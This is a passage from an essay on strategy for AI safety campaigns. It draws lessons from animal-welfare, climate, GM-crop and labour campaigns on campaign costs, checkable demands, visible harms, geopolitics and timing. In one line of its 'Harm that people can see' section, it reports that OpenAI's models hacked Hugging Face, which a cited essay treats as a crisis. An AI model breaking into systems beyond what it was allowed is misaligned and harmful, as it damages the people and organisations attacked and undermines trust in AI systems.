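Johnston's main doubt about Harris's proposal was that conceding to a campaign might cost an AI company far more than concessions on eggs cost a grocer. His example was Google, which declared a "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, even though Google had more than 90% of the search market. If companies are that afraid of falling slightly behind, an ordinary campaign could hardly make it cheaper for them to accept a serious demand than to refuse it.

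Harris replied that the same fear gives campaigners power, because a company in a race will pay a lot to avoid a delay. Johnston came to agree. Suppose each month of lost time costs a company $1 billion, and campaigners ask for outside testing that would delay a release by two weeks, at a cost of about $500 million. If the campaign has a 20% chance of setting the company back three months, perhaps because key researchers leave, refusing has an expected cost of $600 million, so the company concedes. The result is the same if a month is worth $10 billion, because both costs grow tenfold. But at $1 billion a month, a six-month pause would cost $6 billion, and at the same odds the campaign would have to threaten a delay of 30 months.

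This reply works only for campaigns that delay a company. The harm from lost subscriptions and bad press does not grow as the race becomes more valuable, so Johnston's doubt still applies to most boycotts. It also applies to any demand that one company must meet while its rivals carry on as before. Dutch supermarkets avoided this problem by changing chicken breeds together, but they only needed agreement from other shops in a small country.

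The GM study gave three reasons why consumers are unlikely to stop AI development: the companies were not building models for short-term profit, AI has too many uses to boycott, and many people use it free. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic plans to go public, because its investors will care about sales. Harris suggests choosing a company with many products. He found that boycotting a company's whole range disrupted supply more than boycotting one type of product across all companies. By that reasoning, Microsoft is more vulnerable to a boycott than OpenAI, as Nestlé was through its chocolate and coffee.

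Business customers may be a better route. Replying to a commenter, Johnston said that animal campaigners had their greatest success with caterers that run canteens for hospitals and universities. A caterer has few customers, and a single contract can be worth millions. He also counted 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. A university that buys AI for its students could likewise make published safety tests a condition of the contract, and enforce it after the campaigners had gone. But some buyers may want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did.

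### Asks that outsiders can check

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, and that AI safety doesn't have one. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Members may see a change of demand as betrayal, so the movement either splits or keeps asking for something useless. He prefers small groups with narrow causes, and his example to follow is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with a campaign on child sexual abuse material.

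Climate campaigners have had similar trouble with a fixed number. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, the 1.5°C warming target focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to. But many people came to see it as a cliff edge, although scientists had never claimed it was one. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain why it had not already lost.

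Campaigners can avoid this by asking companies to accept an outside body's standard instead of a number. Johnston says animal groups wanted slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best, so companies promised to use whichever breeds a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, approved after university research. He wished AI had a similar body, with no stake in the tests, to approve the work of testing groups such as METR. An AI company could then promise to pass whatever tests that body approved, even before the tests existed.

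The chicken pledges also show a risk of this method, since breed became the main obstacle to keeping them. Leaving the standard open made the pledges easier to win but put off the expensive part until after the campaign. An AI version would need an early date by which the certifier must publish its tests, and a penalty for any company that then refuses them.

Other industries have checked safety without a perfect definition of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that researchers were optimistic about borrowing from the safety rules for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. It also notes difficulties particular to AI, including models whose workings are hard to inspect and safety goals that may be ambiguous. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that, in fields with a long history of safety work, rules and workplace culture make precautions enforceable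 and normal. AI companies have had only a few years to develop such rules and culture.

### Harm that people can see

The Bhopal disaster led to a disclosure law, and the Rana Plaza disaster to a binding safety agreement, because everyone could see what had gone wrong. Some of AI's harms are visible too. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) cites Florida's suit against OpenAI, Character.AI's settlements, and court rulings that chatbots lack the legal protection websites have for what their users post.

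Campaigners sometimes credit a visible victim's case with a change it didn't cause. Waging Nonviolence (2025) says that activists rallied around the arrest of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had wrongly identified, and forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020. His case may have helped campaigners in places that acted later.

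The harder problem is that the harm people can see is not the one many AI safety groups most want to prevent. In an Anthropic survey cited in the climate essay, 64% of people were worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI escaping control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could get the larger risks onto the political agenda. Leicht instead expects the more popular causes to take over the movement. The results of chatbot campaigns so far support his view. Parents won worthwhile protections for children, but the companies did not have to change how they train or test their most powerful models.

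Leicht also points out that road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to speed limits and still see whether they were succeeding. AI safety advocates cannot count catastrophes that have not happened. They could instead count the serious incidents that companies must now report in California, but that number could rise simply because companies report more honestly, just as more honest reporting seemed to raise injury counts in the Bangladeshi factories with better safety committees.

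A disaster might not be enough either. The climate essay adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. The essay argues that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was such a crisis, and that AI safety has plenty of ideas but no broad movement. Campaigners also can't choose the events that change public opinion, though they can prepare for them. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep helped turn opinion against GM crops, although neither was evidence about the crops.

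### Rivalry between countries

No past campaign against a company faced governments that expected as much military power from its product as they now expect from AI. The GM study lists this as one of its main limitations, since European governments could restrict crops without fear of losing an arms race. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that rivalry between countries makes governance reform alone unlikely to prevent many of AI's harms. It therefore recommends organising the engineers and researchers who build the systems. The failed 2026 campaign at Google suggests that rivalry weakens staff campaigns too, because a company can tell its staff that it is helping democracies win.

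One reply is that companies exaggerate the rivalry. Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to national interest, such as warnings about falling behind, were among the most common arguments used to justify capture. The climate essay makes a similar point about American AI companies and China, and adds that campaigners have misjudged China before. They saw it as an obstacle to climate action after it contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

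The solar example is less encouraging than it looks, because China gained a large export industry by making solar panels, while a country that slows its AI development gives something up. It might still agree to limits if it feared losing control of AI as much as it feared its rivals, and if it could check that they were complying. A campaign against a single company can't create those conditions, but it can ask for things that don't slow the company much, such as better protection of model weights against theft. A government worried about its rivals also has reason to want that protection.

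### Speed

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by how quickly the abolitionists changed public opinion. But according to Transformer, 20 years passed between the founding of their committee in 1787 and the law against the slave trade, and about 30 more before slavery itself ended. Modern legislation is faster but still takes years. One American advocate estimated in May 2025 that a bill introduced that month with massive support might produce working rules by October 2027. Allowing for the years needed to build that support, he expected companies to start changing their behavior around 2030.

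Companies can move much faster than legislatures. Google gave up Project Maven about three months after the public learned of it, and OpenAI began amending its Pentagon contract within days. Such quick concessions tend to require little sacrifice, and a company can reverse them just as quickly.

The fast pace of AI development helps campaigners in one way. Food companies often had five or ten years to meet their cage-free pledges, and by then many campaigners had moved on. AI companies release new models every few months, so a promise to publish safety tests before each release comes due while people are still paying attention. Campaigners can find out within a year whether a company has kept its promise, so the company has less reason to hope they will forget it.

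There may be less time to restrain the companies themselves. The climate essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, who warn that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less practical as more companies learn to build them. A campaign aimed at five companies is therefore most useful while those five are well ahead of the rest. The researchers also recommend preparing society for the harms. Climate campaigners resisted that kind of preparation for years because it looked like surrender, and the essay calls their resistance a mistake.

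### Insiders who share the fears

Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!* that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. But some AI leaders say much the same as their critics about the largest risks. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an advertisement that implied AI could kill everyone, according to Landymore (2026) in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

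Advocates disagree about how to use this openness. In 2023 one group attacked safety frameworks it thought inadequate by running adverts that quoted AI leaders' own warnings. Johnston objected in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that this punishes the companies that speak honestly and spares those that keep quiet. He preferred the way Mercy For Animals publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for its chicken pledge, which showed rivals that progress would earn praise.

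One reply was that the public deserves to know when people think their own product might kill everyone. Another was that AI leaders would never go quiet, because they would then lose control of the debate, so one group could praise them while another attacked. Johnston agreed that a movement needs both kinds of group, but he objected to attacks on the partial improvement itself. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only spread the myth that the change was meaningless, although evidence suggested that it nearly halved the hours hens spend suffering.

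The prediction that leaders would keep talking has held up so far, as Anthropic's advertisement suggests. But candour is becoming riskier, which gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence. The non-profits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 cite the companies' own warnings, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the claim that the companies are knowingly building technology with catastrophic risks.

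Shared fears have not stopped AI companies from opposing rules. In August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026), Public Citizen criticised the industry for warning of cyberattacks after it had blocked regulation. Campaigners once used BP's green image to press it into leaving an oil lobbying group. AI safety advocates could similarly ask an AI company that warns of catastrophe to stop paying for lobbying against the safeguards it says are needed. Outsiders could largely check whether it had done so from public records of lobbying and political donations.
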